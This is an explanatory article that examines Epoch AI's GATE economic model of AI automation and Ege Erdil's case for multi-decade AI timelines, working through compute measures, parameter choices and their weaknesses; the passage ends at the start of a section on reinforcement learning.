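# Epoch AI's economic models of automation and the case for multi-decade AI timelines

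## What the models and forecasts try to predict

Epoch AI is a nonprofit research organisation that gathers data on artificial intelligence and studies its future. On 21 March 2025 it released the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model, described in a technical paper, *GATE* (2025). The model links spending on AI to computing power, computing power to the share of human work that AI can do, and that share to the growth of the world economy. Five weeks later Ege Erdil (2025), who had started the GATE project, argued in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* that AI would probably need about 20 more years before it could do all the work that people do through a computer. The model and the essay share many ideas but reach very different conclusions.

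Estimates of when AI might surpass humans span a century. Erdil placed Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, at the short end, because he thought that AI might surpass "almost all humans at almost everything" within two or three years. Economists such as William Nordhaus thought it might take more than a hundred. Opinions about AI's effect on economic growth vary as widely. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025) contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to American output over ten years, with the view that AI could plausibly make world output grow by more than 30% a year, compared with a recent average of about 3%. People in this debate call growth above 30% a year explosive growth.

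### Epoch AI and the makers of GATE

Epoch began in 2021 as a group of volunteers who collected information on hundreds of machine-learning models, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*, and became an organisation in 2022. It now publishes databases, forecasts and tests of AI systems, and sells research to governments and AI companies. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, said in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that the staff disagree about whether advancing AI will benefit society, and that the organisation stays "decidedly neutral" on the question. They also disagree about timelines. Erdil wrote that many others at Epoch expected the automation of remote work much sooner than he did, so his estimate of 20 years does not represent Epoch's view.

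The model's documentation, also by Epoch AI, lists each contributor's role. Erdil initiated the project, built the early prototype and played a central part in the theory. Andrei Potlogea, an economics lecturer at the University of Edinburgh, refined the economic model and much of the exposition, and Tamay Besiroglu coordinated the work. Anson Ho helped choose the numerical settings. Sevilla contributed to the engineering and the writing, and Matthew Barnett contributed to the writing and the settings. Edu Roldán gave technical support. Matej Vrzala and Robert Sandler worked on the interactive version, which lets anyone change the assumptions and rerun the model. Sevilla, Besiroglu, Roldán and Ho were all on the seven-person founding team introduced in Epoch AI's *Announcing Epoch*.

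Less than a month after the release, on 17 April 2025, three of these people announced a start-up in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). The company planned to build simulated workplaces where AI systems could learn ordinary jobs by practice, with "the full automation of the economy" as the goal. Fortune reported that Barnett had already left Epoch by then, and Sevilla wrote in June that Besiroglu and three other employees had left to create Mechanize. Erdil's essay appeared in Epoch's newsletter nine days after the announcement, and Epoch's site now describes him as a former researcher.

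The Mechanize venture might have influenced the essay. Its founders were betting that most of the value of AI would come from ordinary labour, and Erdil's reasons for late dates rely on the same belief. But someone selling automation has little to gain from telling investors that it is 20 years away.

### Counting computation

GATE and its predecessors all start with a count of FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic operations on a computer, such as one multiplication. The work that goes into training a model is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of the hardware in FLOP per second or per year. The Nvidia H100, the leading chip for AI training when the *GATE* paper came out, cost about $30,000 and performed around 10^15 operations a second, or 3 × 10^22 in a year. The paper puts the largest training run at the start of 2025 at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, which would have taken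 one H100 more than 1,500 years of continuous running.

Each increase of one in the exponent means ten times as much computation, or one order of magnitude, so a training run of 10^36 FLOP would be a hundred billion times as large as one of 10^25 FLOP.

Developers use training compute once to create a model, and inference compute, also called runtime compute, every time somebody runs it. Economists would call the trained model non-rival, because one person's use of it leaves no less of it for others. In GATE, training compute largely determines which tasks AI can do, and inference compute determines how many AI workers can do them at the same time.

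The division is not exact, since extra inference can also make a given system more capable. A chess program plays better with a minute to look ahead than with a second. The same effect occurs in reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through long intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The intermediate steps improve the answers, but each answer takes more computation.

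A developer who finds a way to train an equally good model with half the operations has in effect doubled the hardware. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying the physical computation by the improvement in algorithms since a base year. It is measured in effective FLOP, or eFLOP. The studies behind GATE suggest that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every 8 to 16 months. GATE's base year is 2025, so if the computation needed halved once a year, a training run of 10^25 FLOP in 2028 would count as 8 × 10^25 eFLOP.

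The measure is convenient, but it treats a better algorithm as equivalent to more chips, at every scale and for every skill. Erdil, who had worked on several of the estimates of algorithmic progress, wrote in his essay that the field's understanding of software efficiency was still "quite poor".

### From the brain to the world economy

The idea of forecasting AI from the amount of computation available is decades old, but GATE's immediate ancestor is a draft report from July 2020. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much computation it would take to train transformative AI. The term means, in the words of Holden Karnofsky's lay summary, *Forecasting Transformative AI*, "AI powerful enough to bring us into a new, qualitatively different future." Ajeya Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, and took the human brain as her yardstick.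 She put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and guessed that a comparable artificial system would need ten times as much. To get from there to the cost of training, she multiplied three quantities:

- the computation the system performs per second of its own experience;
- the length of experience it needs before it can tell whether it has done well, which she called the effective horizon;
- the number of such stretches it must go through in order to learn.

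Cotra's largest source of uncertainty was the effective horizon, or how long a model must act before it gets the feedback it needs to learn a task. This may be about a second for producing a grammatical sentence and years for running a long project. Her median estimate therefore ranged from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP across the hypotheses she weighted most heavily. She converted these estimates into dates by projecting how fast algorithms would improve and how much computation developers would be able to afford.

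Cotra's central date fell in the 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a February 2026 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, treats that date as no longer plausible and notes that Cotra had moved to 2040 by 2022. Alexander still found the premises "impressively correct", which gives some support to later models that kept them.

Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, kept Cotra's premise that capability rises with effective training compute. In Cotra's model, chips and algorithms improved at steady exponential rates. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, made their improvement depend on research spending, which he expected to rise as the payoff from advanced AI came closer. He also let AI automate some tasks before it could do all of them. How gradually this happens depends on the FLOP gap, which he defined as the ratio between the computation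 needed for AI that can do 100% of cognitive tasks and that needed for AI that can readily do 20%. His best guess was a factor of 10,000. Some of the tasks automated early are in AI research, so progress speeds up before AI can do everything. Alexander's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* reports that going from 20% to 100% takes about three years in the model. Epoch wrote the model's code and ran the simulations, according to Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

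GATE took its central figure for full automation, 10^36.5 eFLOP, from Cotra and the idea of the FLOP gap from Davidson. Davidson forecast the growth of AI spending himself, but GATE calculates it by modeling how the economy responds to automation. Each year, a hypothetical planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, chips, and research into hardware and software, aiming to make a typical household as well off as possible over time. The proceeds of automation pay for more AI. Economists call this an integrated assessment model, a term familiar from climate economics, where such models combine a simple model of the atmosphere with a model of the economy.

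GATE's compute requirement draws on Cotra's estimate, which is stated in terms of 2020 algorithms. GATE counts effective compute from 2025, and the appendix that justifies the figure gives no conversion between the two, which could introduce an error. If algorithmic progress halves the requirement every year, five years of progress would lower it by a factor of 32, or one and a half orders of magnitude. That is small compared with the range GATE's users can choose from, 10^33 to 10^41, but large enough to change the forecast dates.

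### A conditional model is not a forecast

GATE calculates what follows from dozens of assumptions, much as a mortgage calculator works out the monthly payment at a given interest rate without predicting that rate. Epoch states in its documentation that "the model's predictions are not meant to represent Epoch AI's forecasts", and calls them conditional forecasts, which hold only if the assumptions do. Turning them into an actual forecast requires judging how probable the assumptions are and allowing for what the model leaves out. A default run does neither. It uses a central guess for each setting and gives no probability that all the guesses are right together.

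Some of the conditions are built into the model, and users cannot adjust them. GATE has no technological progress outside AI, which biases its predicted growth downwards. It also lets AI without a body replace people in every task, including those that would in practice require robots, which biases predicted growth upwards. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post that launched the model, acknowledges that such simplifications lead to "some unrealistic predictions". For example, at the default settings, the model's planner immediately invests about a fifth of world output in AI.

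Despite the disclaimer, GATE has been used to make claims about the world that events can support or undermine. The technical paper suggests that the planner's path "may be a reasonable forecast" if the key markets are competitive. Three months after the launch, Potlogea and Ho argued that the simulations should shift people's opinions. They found it equally hard to justify high confidence that explosive growth is impossible and near-certainty that it will happen. The economist Ben Golub, who reviewed the model for Epoch, thought several of its assumptions were controversial but valued it as "a starting point to argue about".

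At its default settings, GATE projects that the world economy will grow by 23% in 2027. Potlogea and Ho call that "extremely unlikely", and their colleague Erdil, who led the model's design, put the full automation of remote work about 20 years away, in the mid-2040s. The gap exists partly because GATE calculates what follows from a set of assumptions, which its developers need not believe. Less extreme settings also close some of the gap. In the launch post, Epoch AI reported that even on conservative assumptions the world could assemble enough effective compute to automate most tasks within two decades, which is not far from Erdil's date.

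The difference in milestones, by contrast, makes the puzzle harder. Full automation in GATE covers every task in the economy, including physical work. Erdil's milestone covers only work done through a computer, which is easier to automate and should be automated sooner. He also couldn't accept GATE's early boom and delay only the last stage of automation, because he doesn't expect the economy to accelerate greatly until AI has automated much of it. Like GATE, he predicts explosive growth after that.

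Erdil's view therefore differs from his model's default run in how long broad automation will take. His estimate depends on how fast people will actually spend money on AI, how much computation it takes to replace a worker, and whether more computation will supply the skills that AI still lacks. His doubts on these points also lead him to disagree with forecasts that have much shorter timelines, such as *AI 2027*, a scenario that gives dates for rapid AI progress and appeared in the same month as his essay.

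## How GATE turns spending into compute and compute into automated tasks

The date of full automation in GATE depends on how much effective compute a dollar buys and how many of the economy's tasks AI can do with a given amount of effective compute. The planner's spending on chips and on research into hardware and algorithms determines the first.

### Research on chips and algorithms

The *GATE* paper measures hardware efficiency, H, as the number of operations per year that a dollar's worth of chips can perform. The starting value is 10^18, roughly an H100's yearly output divided by its price. Software efficiency, S, is the number of effective FLOP that each physical FLOP is worth, and by definition it starts at 1 in 2025. Both grow according to a law that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain productivity growth in general. For hardware it is

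growth rate of H = θ × R^λ × H^(−φ)

where R is yearly spending on hardware research. The exponent λ describes how much more progress extra spending buys, and φ describes how much harder progress becomes as the easy ideas run out. The constant θ scales the result so that the simulation starts at a chosen growth rate, which is 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software.

Extra research spending speeds up progress only slightly. With λ at its default of 0.14, doubling the hardware research budget raises the growth rate from 27.5% to about 30%, and a tenfold increase raises it to 38%. There is little evidence for this value of λ. The best data came from Stockfish, a chess program, where progress responded to programmers' labour with an exponent of about 0.4. GATE lowers this to 0.14 because more money does not buy proportionally more research, and it uses the same value for chips.

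Over the long run, the ratio λ/φ matters more than either exponent. If research spending grows steadily, efficiency eventually grows λ/φ times as fast, as long as it is far from any ceiling. Epoch AI's documentation gives this ratio as 5.2 for hardware and 1.25 for software, and lists it among the settings that most affect the results. The exponents printed in the paper imply much lower ratios, 1.8 and 0.44, because the φ values were calculated from the original λ of 0.4 but paired with the reduced λ of 0.14. The two software ratios fall on opposite sides of 1, the value above which progress could keep accelerating.

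A smaller inconsistency is that the starting growth rates for hardware and software assume different compounding. The 27.5% rate for hardware gives a doubling time of two and a half years if growth compounds continuously, but the 70% rate for software gives the intended 16 months only if growth compounds once a year. Software efficiency would double every 12 months if the 70% rate were used in the continuous equation.

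Even 16 months may be too slow. Epoch chose that figure, at the slow end of the published estimates, because it expected progress towards automating every task to lag behind progress on narrow tests. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, drawing on later Epoch figures, puts algorithmic progress at a factor of three a year. Cotra had put it at only about 30% a year. According to the essay, this error explains most of the gap between her dates and those that now seem plausible.

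Neither kind of efficiency can improve forever, so GATE multiplies each growth rate by a factor that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at a ceiling:

Λ = (log H_max − log H) ÷ (log H_max − log H_start)

The default ceiling for hardware is 10^23 operations per year per dollar, five orders of magnitude above the starting value. Once chips have improved by one order of magnitude, the factor is four fifths. The ceiling comes from an estimate of how many operations conventional chips could ever perform per joule, and it assumes that electricity costs a tenth of today's price and chips last ten years. The estimate is for 4-bit numbers, which take little energy to process. The paper notes that 16-bit numbers would lower the limit about sixteenfold, but uses the 4-bit figure.

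For software, the paper's table and Epoch's documentation put the ceiling at 10^4, while the heading of the paper's own justification gives 10^5. After a hundredfold improvement, growth would run at half its unconstrained rate under the lower ceiling and at three fifths under the higher one. The paper calls the setting "highly speculative", and its three lines of evidence point to very different numbers:

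- A theoretical minimum for an image classifier suggests that its training could become ten orders of magnitude cheaper.
- The computation a human brain performs in 30 years is twelve orders below Davidson's median estimate for training human-level AI.
- Algorithms improved by about four orders in the decade after 2014, and could plausibly do so again.

Epoch's default follows the third argument, the most cautious. If software kept improving by a factor of three a year, it would use up all four orders of magnitude in a little over eight years.

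### The price of building quickly

The planner also needs chips to run the software on. GATE calls the world's stock of AI computing power Q, measured in FLOP per year. Each year the stock changes by

change in Q = n × H − δ × Q

where n is what the year's new chips would cost at the base price, and δ is the share of the stock lost each year, 30% by default. That share comes from Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory whose 18,688 graphics chips lasted 2.8 years on average before they failed. Chips also lose value because better ones replace them, but the Titan figure counts only failures.

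A better algorithm makes every chip already installed more productive, whereas a better chip design helps only with chips bought afterwards. Golub knew of no earlier economic model that made this distinction and considered it critical for understanding investment in AI.

Buying chips faster makes each of them more expensive. Factories, lithography machines and specialised chemicals are all hard to supply at short notice, and GATE represents these obstacles with an adjustment cost:

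total cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × n × H ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

The exponent χ sets how steeply the cost rises and has a default of 4. The timescale a is two years. If the planner adds as many chips in a year as the world already has, n × H ÷ Q equals 1. The term in round brackets is 3, and its fourth power is 81. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 8, which is χ times a, gives 10, so the new chips cost ten times the base price on average. The last one costs 27 times the base price. Even replacing the 30% of chips that fail each year costs an average of 2.3 times the base price per chip.

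The two-year timescale has some empirical support, since a study of 635 chip factories built between 1990 and 2020 found that they took 1.6 to 2.2 years to start production. The exponent has no empirical support; economists usually let adjustment costs rise with the square of investment, but GATE's developers chose a higher power because they thought the chip supply was harder to expand. Golub wanted a clearer justification for the formulas, especially for adjustment costs. The paper's illustration of these costs is also wrong. For a case with an exponent of 2, a timescale of one year, and spending on chips equal to the value of the existing stock, it reports that adjustment costs consume about 70% of the money, but the formula gives about 27%.

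The formula can be tested against the recent build-out, in which installed compute has doubled roughly every seven months. Sustaining that pace while replacing failed chips means adding new chips at a yearly rate of about 1.5 times the existing stock. At that rate, the formula gives an average cost of about 21 times the base price. Buyers have not been paying close to that premium. The H100's $30,000 was a market price during a boom, and if it already included a 21-fold premium, the chip would have cost about $1,400 in a calm market.

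GATE's other starting values partly offset the steep costs. The model starts with $200 billion of yearly spending on AI hardware and a usable stock of 10^28 FLOP per year. The formula then allows additions of 128% of the stock in a year, which would double it in eight or nine months, close to the real pace. But the stock is this small only because GATE's developers took an estimate of 10^29 for the world's computing power and cut it tenfold, on the grounds that much of it could not go to AI. They made no such cut for new chips. With a starting stock of 10^29, the same $200 billion buys additions of only 51%, and the stock takes more than three years to double. Tripling the spending raises the additions to 82%.

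Actual deliveries have grown much faster. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of two million H100s. One supplier's quarter can't establish a trend, but those chips can perform about 6 × 10^28 FLOP per year, more than half of GATE's starting value of 10^29 for the whole world.

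The default adjustment cost therefore looks too steep for the build-out so far, which biases GATE towards later dates. It may still be reasonable for the much larger build-out in the default run. The formula depends only on percentage growth, so doubling a small industry costs proportionally as much as doubling a huge one. In practice, a small industry can take over factory space and suppliers from other products, but an industry that absorbs nearly $20 trillion a year, as AI immediately does in GATE's default run, would have to build its own. At that scale, the steep exponent means that a hundred times the initial spending, if it all went on chips, would buy only four or five times as many.

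Ryan Greenblatt, who reviewed the paper for Epoch, thought GATE showed better than earlier models how income from automation pays for more chip factories. The adjustment cost determines how quickly that money turns into computing power. GATE also caps total computing power at 2 × 10^38 FLOP per year because chips give off heat, but the cap is ten orders of magnitude above the starting stock and hardly affects the years before full automation.

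### From training compute to automated tasks

GATE adds each year's training compute to a running total, as though developers trained a single model continuously. Real developers train many models, but compute grows exponentially, so the latest training uses far more compute than all earlier training combined, and the simplification changes little. The total starts at 5 × 10^25 eFLOP.

The model then converts training compute into f, the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. The conversion uses the full-automation threshold T, which is the effective compute needed for every task, and the FLOP gap Δ, which is the number of orders of magnitude over which automation spreads. If C is the effective training compute, including an allowance for models that use more inference, then:

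- f stays at its starting value of 10% while C is below T ÷ 10^Δ;
- between that point and T, f = 10% + 90% × [log C − log (T ÷ 10^Δ)] ÷ Δ, with logarithms to base 10;
- f is 100% once C exceeds T.

By default T is 10^36.5, about 10.8 orders of magnitude above the largest training run at the start of 2025. The user sets the FLOP gap as a fraction of that distance. The default fraction is 0.55, so the gap is 5.9 orders of magnitude and further automation begins near 10^30.6 eFLOP. After that, every tenfold increase in effective compute automates another 15% of all tasks. The heading above the paper's justification of this default gives 0.52, which would move the starting point to 10^30.9 and the rate to 16%.

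Automation is more gradual in GATE than in Davidson's model. Going from automating 20% of all tasks to automating 100% takes 5.3 orders of magnitude more compute, compared with four for cognitive tasks in Davidson's model.

Because the form is logarithmic, each step requires ten times as much training compute as the one before. Under the default settings, the last 15% of tasks require more training compute than all the others combined. GATE's developers chose this curve because it is easy to work with, and they note that the model can use any other. A curve that rose steeply at first and then flattened would bring large economic effects sooner without changing the date of full automation.

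The initial 10% is a rough inference from economic data. World spending on computing rose from nothing to about 0.1% of output by the 2000s, which in GATE's production function implies that computers do about a tenth of all tasks. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo also found that automation had changed the task content of production by about 10% between 1987 and 2017. Neither figure measures what AI in particular could do in 2025.

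The FLOP gap has even weaker support. GATE's developers started from studies that forecast substantial automation within a decade, and assumed that a decade of progress would add five orders of magnitude of compute, which gives about 10^30.5 eFLOP and a fraction of 0.55. But *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that effective compute for training has been growing by a factor of 10.7 a year, or ten orders of magnitude in a decade. At that rate, the same reasoning would put the start of further automation near 10^36 eFLOP, almost at T, and AI would go from doing a tenth of all tasks to doing all of them in about six months. The developers surely didn't intend this result, which shows how little the argument constrains the setting. Users can choose any fraction from 0.4 to 0.8.

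If the largest training run grows 10.7 times a year, it would reach about 6 × 10^27 eFLOP at the end of 2026. GATE's default allowance for inference multiplies this by about 300, which is still only half of what further automation requires. The default curve therefore implies that the share of the economy's tasks AI could do would be no larger at the end of 2026 than at the start of 2025. This is hard to believe. In February 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* described AI systems that could do most tasks that take a person seconds and were progressing through tasks that take hours. The flat part of the curve is best seen as a simplification that is acceptable in a model of the next few decades but misleading about the next few years.

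### Where the threshold comes from

Epoch's documentation also lists T among the settings that matter most. The table shows roughly how the date of full automation varies across T's permitted range. It holds the gap fraction at 0.55 and assumes that effective training compute grows at a constant rate from the start of 2025, either by a factor of 10.7 a year, as reported in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, or by a factor of 3.6 a year, as Cotra and Davidson had expected.

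| Threshold T (eFLOP) | Orders of magnitude above the largest run | Further automation starts (eFLOP) | Tasks automated per order after that | Full automation at 10.7 times a year | Full automation at 3.6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 | 7.3 | 10^29.0 | 22% | 2032 | 2038 |
| 10^36.5 | 10.8 | 10^30.6 | 15% | 2035 | 2044 |
| 10^41 | 15.3 | 10^32.6 | 11% | 2039 | 2052 |

Allowing for inference would bring every date forward, by about two and a half years in the faster column and four and a half in the slower one, so the middle row would reach full automation in 2033 or 2039. In the full model, growth responds to the planner's spending and slows as hardware and software approach their ceilings, so the table shows only how sensitive the date is to T. Still, the table's results are close to GATE's own. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecast by the group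 behind *AI 2027*, reports that GATE's median settings lead to human-level AI in 2034.

The date is eight years later at the highest threshold than at the lowest if compute grows quickly, and fourteen years later if it grows slowly. An error in T shifts the date less when compute grows quickly, because each order of magnitude takes less time to cross.

T is the weakest of the important inputs because it comes from Cotra's comparison with the human brain rather than from any observation of AI. Researchers can measure how fast chips improve or how much companies spend, and correct the model when its assumptions are wrong. Until AI can do every task, they can only infer T from how automation progresses, and the flat part of GATE's curve makes that difficult. At the growth rate measured so far, the lowest value of T implies that AI could do about 39% of all tasks by the end of 2026, while the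 default and highest values both imply 10%. Nobody can yet measure the economy's tasks well enough to tell which figure is closer.

Cotra's figure estimates the compute for transformative AI, which need not do every job, but GATE uses it as the requirement for automating every task in the economy, including physical ones. This could make T too low. The mismatch between the two base years could instead make T too high. If algorithms improved by a factor of three a year between 2020 and 2025, the same requirement would be about 2.4 orders of magnitude lower in GATE's units, and full automation would arrive more than two years earlier at the faster growth rate in the table.

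There are still reasons to take the estimate seriously. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that Cotra's highest and lowest estimates largely cancel out, so the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the most plausible comparison, a brain-sized system that learns from tasks lasting hours or days. The AI Futures Project thinks forecasts based on the brain have a "surprisingly good track record", noting that Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted around 2000 that human-level AI would arrive in the late 2020s. But the same method led the roboticist Hans Moravec to predict 2010 and later revise the date to 2040, so its track record depends partly on which forecasts one counts.

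The AI Futures Project itself no longer bases its estimate on the brain. Its model estimates the compute requirement from the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. The research group METR measures that length by how long the tasks take skilled people. The forecasters extend the trend in task length to the point where AI could replace all of an AI developer's programmers. Each new model adds a data point, which is a great advantage, but the forecasters have to guess how long the tasks must be. The method also wouldn't supply GATE with a value for T, because a trend in programming is weak evidence of how much compute AI would need for nursing or plumbing.

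### What the compute measure leaves out

GATE assumes that enough effective compute will eventually automate any task. It has no separate input for the data that AI systems learn from. The *GATE* paper acknowledges that this omission could make its timelines "overly optimistic", since a shortage of good data might limit AI progress even when chips are plentiful. The risk is greatest for work that involves physical objects or experiments, where each example takes time and equipment to produce. Public text on the internet is also running out. The paper names data as one of the first things to add to a future version.

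The size of the error is unknown. The AI Futures Project's model implicitly assumes that data improves in proportion to algorithms, and one of the project's forecasters guessed that modeling data explicitly would lengthen timelines "a bit". The effect could be larger in GATE, which covers physical work as well as programming.

Reducing all progress to one number causes further problems. Some algorithmic advances let models perform existing tasks with less computation but don't enable new ones. Distillation, for example, trains a small model to imitate a large one, so that more people can afford to use the same skills. GATE treats such advances as if they let AI perform new tasks. An improvement may also save much more computation in large models than in small ones, in which case measurements on today's systems would be a poor guide to how much it would save in the systems of the 2030s.

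Training runs might also become too large to carry out. Some steps in training have to happen in sequence, and chips have to exchange data, so adding chips eventually stops helping. Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, whose work the paper cites, found in 2024 that the resulting delays could severely limit training somewhere between 10^28 and 10^31 FLOP. GATE leaves out this limit. If training stopped growing at 10^28 FLOP and software reached its default ceiling of 10^4, effective training compute would stop at 10^32 eFLOP. With the allowance for inference, GATE's curve would then level off with about 70% of tasks automated. If training instead stopped growing at 10^31 FLOP, full automation would still be possible.

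GATE also simplifies work. It places tasks along a single line from easy to hard, and AI always masters them in that order. GATE doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive work or routine from non-routine work, as economists usually do. The paper acknowledges that separating manual from cognitive tasks would probably matter most, because AI has advanced more slowly in the physical world. GATE's developers left this distinction out because it would have made the model harder to solve and they lacked good measurements of what physical tasks are worth or how robots would perform them.

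The list of tasks in GATE is also fixed, though new kinds of work may appear as AI takes over old ones. Golub's example was taking part in medical trials of drugs that AI has developed. Higher profits can make automation happen sooner in GATE, but they can't change which tasks are automated first, even though companies would presumably concentrate on the most valuable ones.

This limits GATE's usefulness in the debate about timelines. The model can give a year in which AI does half of all tasks, but not whether that half includes accounting, cooking or surgery. Remote work has no set place on the line, so the model can't give a date for Erdil's milestone.

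## How the model handles reasoning models

OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, six months before the *GATE* paper came out. GATE accounts for their longer thinking by letting extra inference compute substitute for training compute, up to a limit.

### Trading inference for training

GATE calculates what an AI system can do from

capability = C_T × ι^(1/m)

where C_T is the effective compute of the largest training run and ι is the factor by which the developer multiplies inference. The exponent m is the number of orders of magnitude of inference that replace one order of magnitude of training. Its default is 2. With a hundred times the minimum inference, a model from a run of 10^30 eFLOP can therefore do what a model from a run of 10^31 does with the minimum.

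The substitution stops when inference reaches 10^5 times the minimum. GATE's developers based this limit on a 2023 study by Villalobos and Atkinson, who found that two to six orders of magnitude of extra inference can make up for less training, depending on the task. GATE allows four orders of magnitude for this tradeoff and a fifth for overtraining, which means training a model for longer than its size warrants so that it needs less compute to run. The minimum is set for a model that has been overtrained as much as possible. A developer who gives up overtraining saves training compute but needs about ten times the inference.

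When m is 2, the limit is equivalent to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, or a factor of about 300. Once automation is under way, each order of magnitude lets AI do about another 15% of all tasks, so inference can add up to 38 percentage points to the share that AI can do. The hardest tasks, which need a training run of 10^36.5 eFLOP at minimum inference, become possible with a run of 10^34 eFLOP.

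These results depend heavily on m. The paper puts observed values between 1 and 2, and users can choose anything from 1 to 4. If m were 1, the same limit would equal five orders of magnitude. AI could then have done slightly more than the initial 10% of tasks at the start of 2025 and, at recent growth rates, about 40% by the end of 2026. The implausible flat stretch at the start of GATE's automation curve would disappear. If m were 4, the limit would equal only 1.25 orders of magnitude.

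Epoch AI's later analysis, *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, allows a rough check on the default. It estimates how much more pre-training (the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text) an ordinary model would have needed to match its reasoning counterpart. Epoch fitted a curve of test scores against pre-training compute for one family of models, then read off the compute matching the reasoning model's score. On a test of PhD-level science questions, OpenAI's o1 did as well as its likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have done with about nine times the pre-training compute. For Anthropic's Claude models, the central estimate was about ten times, within a range from 1 to 100.

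Claude 3.7 Sonnet can run with or without extended thinking, so Epoch could separate the gains from reasoning training and longer thinking. The two contributed about equally, each equivalent to roughly tripling training compute. Longer thinking used 10 to 20 times as many output tokens, the word fragments a model writes. Equating a threefold increase in training compute with a 10- to 20-fold increase in inference compute gives an m between 2 and 2.6, close to GATE's default. The estimate is fragile because it assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just its predecessor with reasoning training added.

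### The cost of the hardest tasks

A task that extra inference has made possible may still be far too expensive to automate. In GATE, the yearly inference compute for one digital worker, the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one person, is

compute per worker = (C_i ÷ C_T)^m × 10^(15 + 9i)

where i is the task's place on the line from easiest (0) to hardest (1), and C_i is the training compute that the task requires at minimum inference. The factor in brackets is a penalty for insufficient training, and it drops out once C_T exceeds C_i. What remains is the minimum. It starts at 10^15 eFLOP a year, roughly what an early character-recognition program would need to read 20 characters a second, and rises to 10^24. The upper figure comes from an estimate of the computation in a human brain, raised by one or two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient.

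With a training run of 10^34 eFLOP, AI can only just do the hardest tasks. The run is 2.5 orders of magnitude short of the requirement, so the penalty is a factor of 10^5 and each digital worker needs 10^29 eFLOP a year. That is ten times the compute GATE assumes was available for all AI use worldwide at the start of 2025.

The world would have much more computing power by then, but still not enough. Hardware that could complete the training run in a year could instead run about 100,000 digital workers on the hardest tasks. GATE starts with 3.6 billion human workers, and if their work were spread evenly, 36 million of them would be doing the hardest 1% of tasks. Replacing those people would take around 3 × 10^36 eFLOP a year. A developer could use about the same amount once to complete a training run of 10^36.5 eFLOP, after which each digital worker would need only 10^24 eFLOP. Finishing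 the training would therefore take less compute overall for anyone who wanted these workers for longer than about a year.

The penalty matters less for easier tasks. A digital worker on a task halfway along the line needs about 3 × 10^19 eFLOP a year, or a hundred times as much if training compute falls one order of magnitude short. Even with that penalty, a single H100 with 2025 software could run about ten such workers.

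In comments that Epoch AI published, Greenblatt asked whether including inference compute makes any difference to the model. It brings the date of full automation forward by a few years. But whether or not inference compute can substitute for training compute, AI can do the hardest tasks with little compute only when the training run approaches 10^36.5. Until then, a few digital workers join tens of millions of people on those tasks, and output hardly changes. GATE still counts those tasks as automated, so its date for full automation can fall well before AI takes over the work.

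### Golub's objection and the price of a capability

In the review that Epoch AI published, Golub thought the trade-off needed a more explicit economic interpretation. According to the draft he read, a larger model needs less inference for a complex task. Yet the largest models usually cost the most per token. He guessed that they solve problems more directly and so need fewer tokens, but he wanted the developers to quantify this. He also wondered whether part of the high price recovers the cost of training.

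A comparison in Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) suggests Golub's guess was right. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of the problems in FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Token use fell nearly ninefold, but the cost fell only threefold because each token cost about three times as much. GATE has no separate terms for token count and token price. It also assumes that the most advanced model does every automated task, even the simplest, at no extra cost. This assumption removes the expense Golub was asking about, though GATE's developers expected it to matter little.

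The falling price of a given capability provides another test of the formula. METR (2026) defines this price as the lowest spending at which a model reaches a fixed score, which is finite only if the model can reach that score. If effective training compute grows tenfold a year and m is 2, the penalty shrinks a hundredfold each year. Better chips and algorithms also make each effective FLOP about 2.2 times cheaper a year. In GATE, a task that has just become possible at the inference limit therefore becomes more than 200 times cheaper each year for two and a half years, then only 2.2 times cheaper a year.

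Measured prices have mostly fallen at a rate between these two. *The Price of Progress*, a study of what it has cost to run standard tests, finds that the price of a given score drops *The Price of Progress* (2025)

 by a factor of five to ten a year on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering. Epoch's essay arrives at roughly the same rate. Other estimates run higher. Epoch AI had earlier reported declines of 9 to 900 times a year, but its 2026 essay calls those figures imperfect evidence because they ignore the longer outputs of reasoning models. *Inference costs for hard coding tasks halve roughly every two months* covers two programming tests, and its headline rate amounts to a factor of 64 a year. Few of these scores required anything near 10^5 times the minimum inference, so the steepest part of GATE's price curve remains largely untested. For tasks that AI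 can already do comfortably, GATE's 2.2 looks too slow.

FLOP may also be a poor unit for inference, which depends on memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. GATE would not capture this difference because it measures digital workers in FLOP.

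### Reinforcement learning in GATE and in practice

GATE has no variable for reinforcement learning. The computation it takes counts towards the largest training run, as though it were interchangeable with pre-training.

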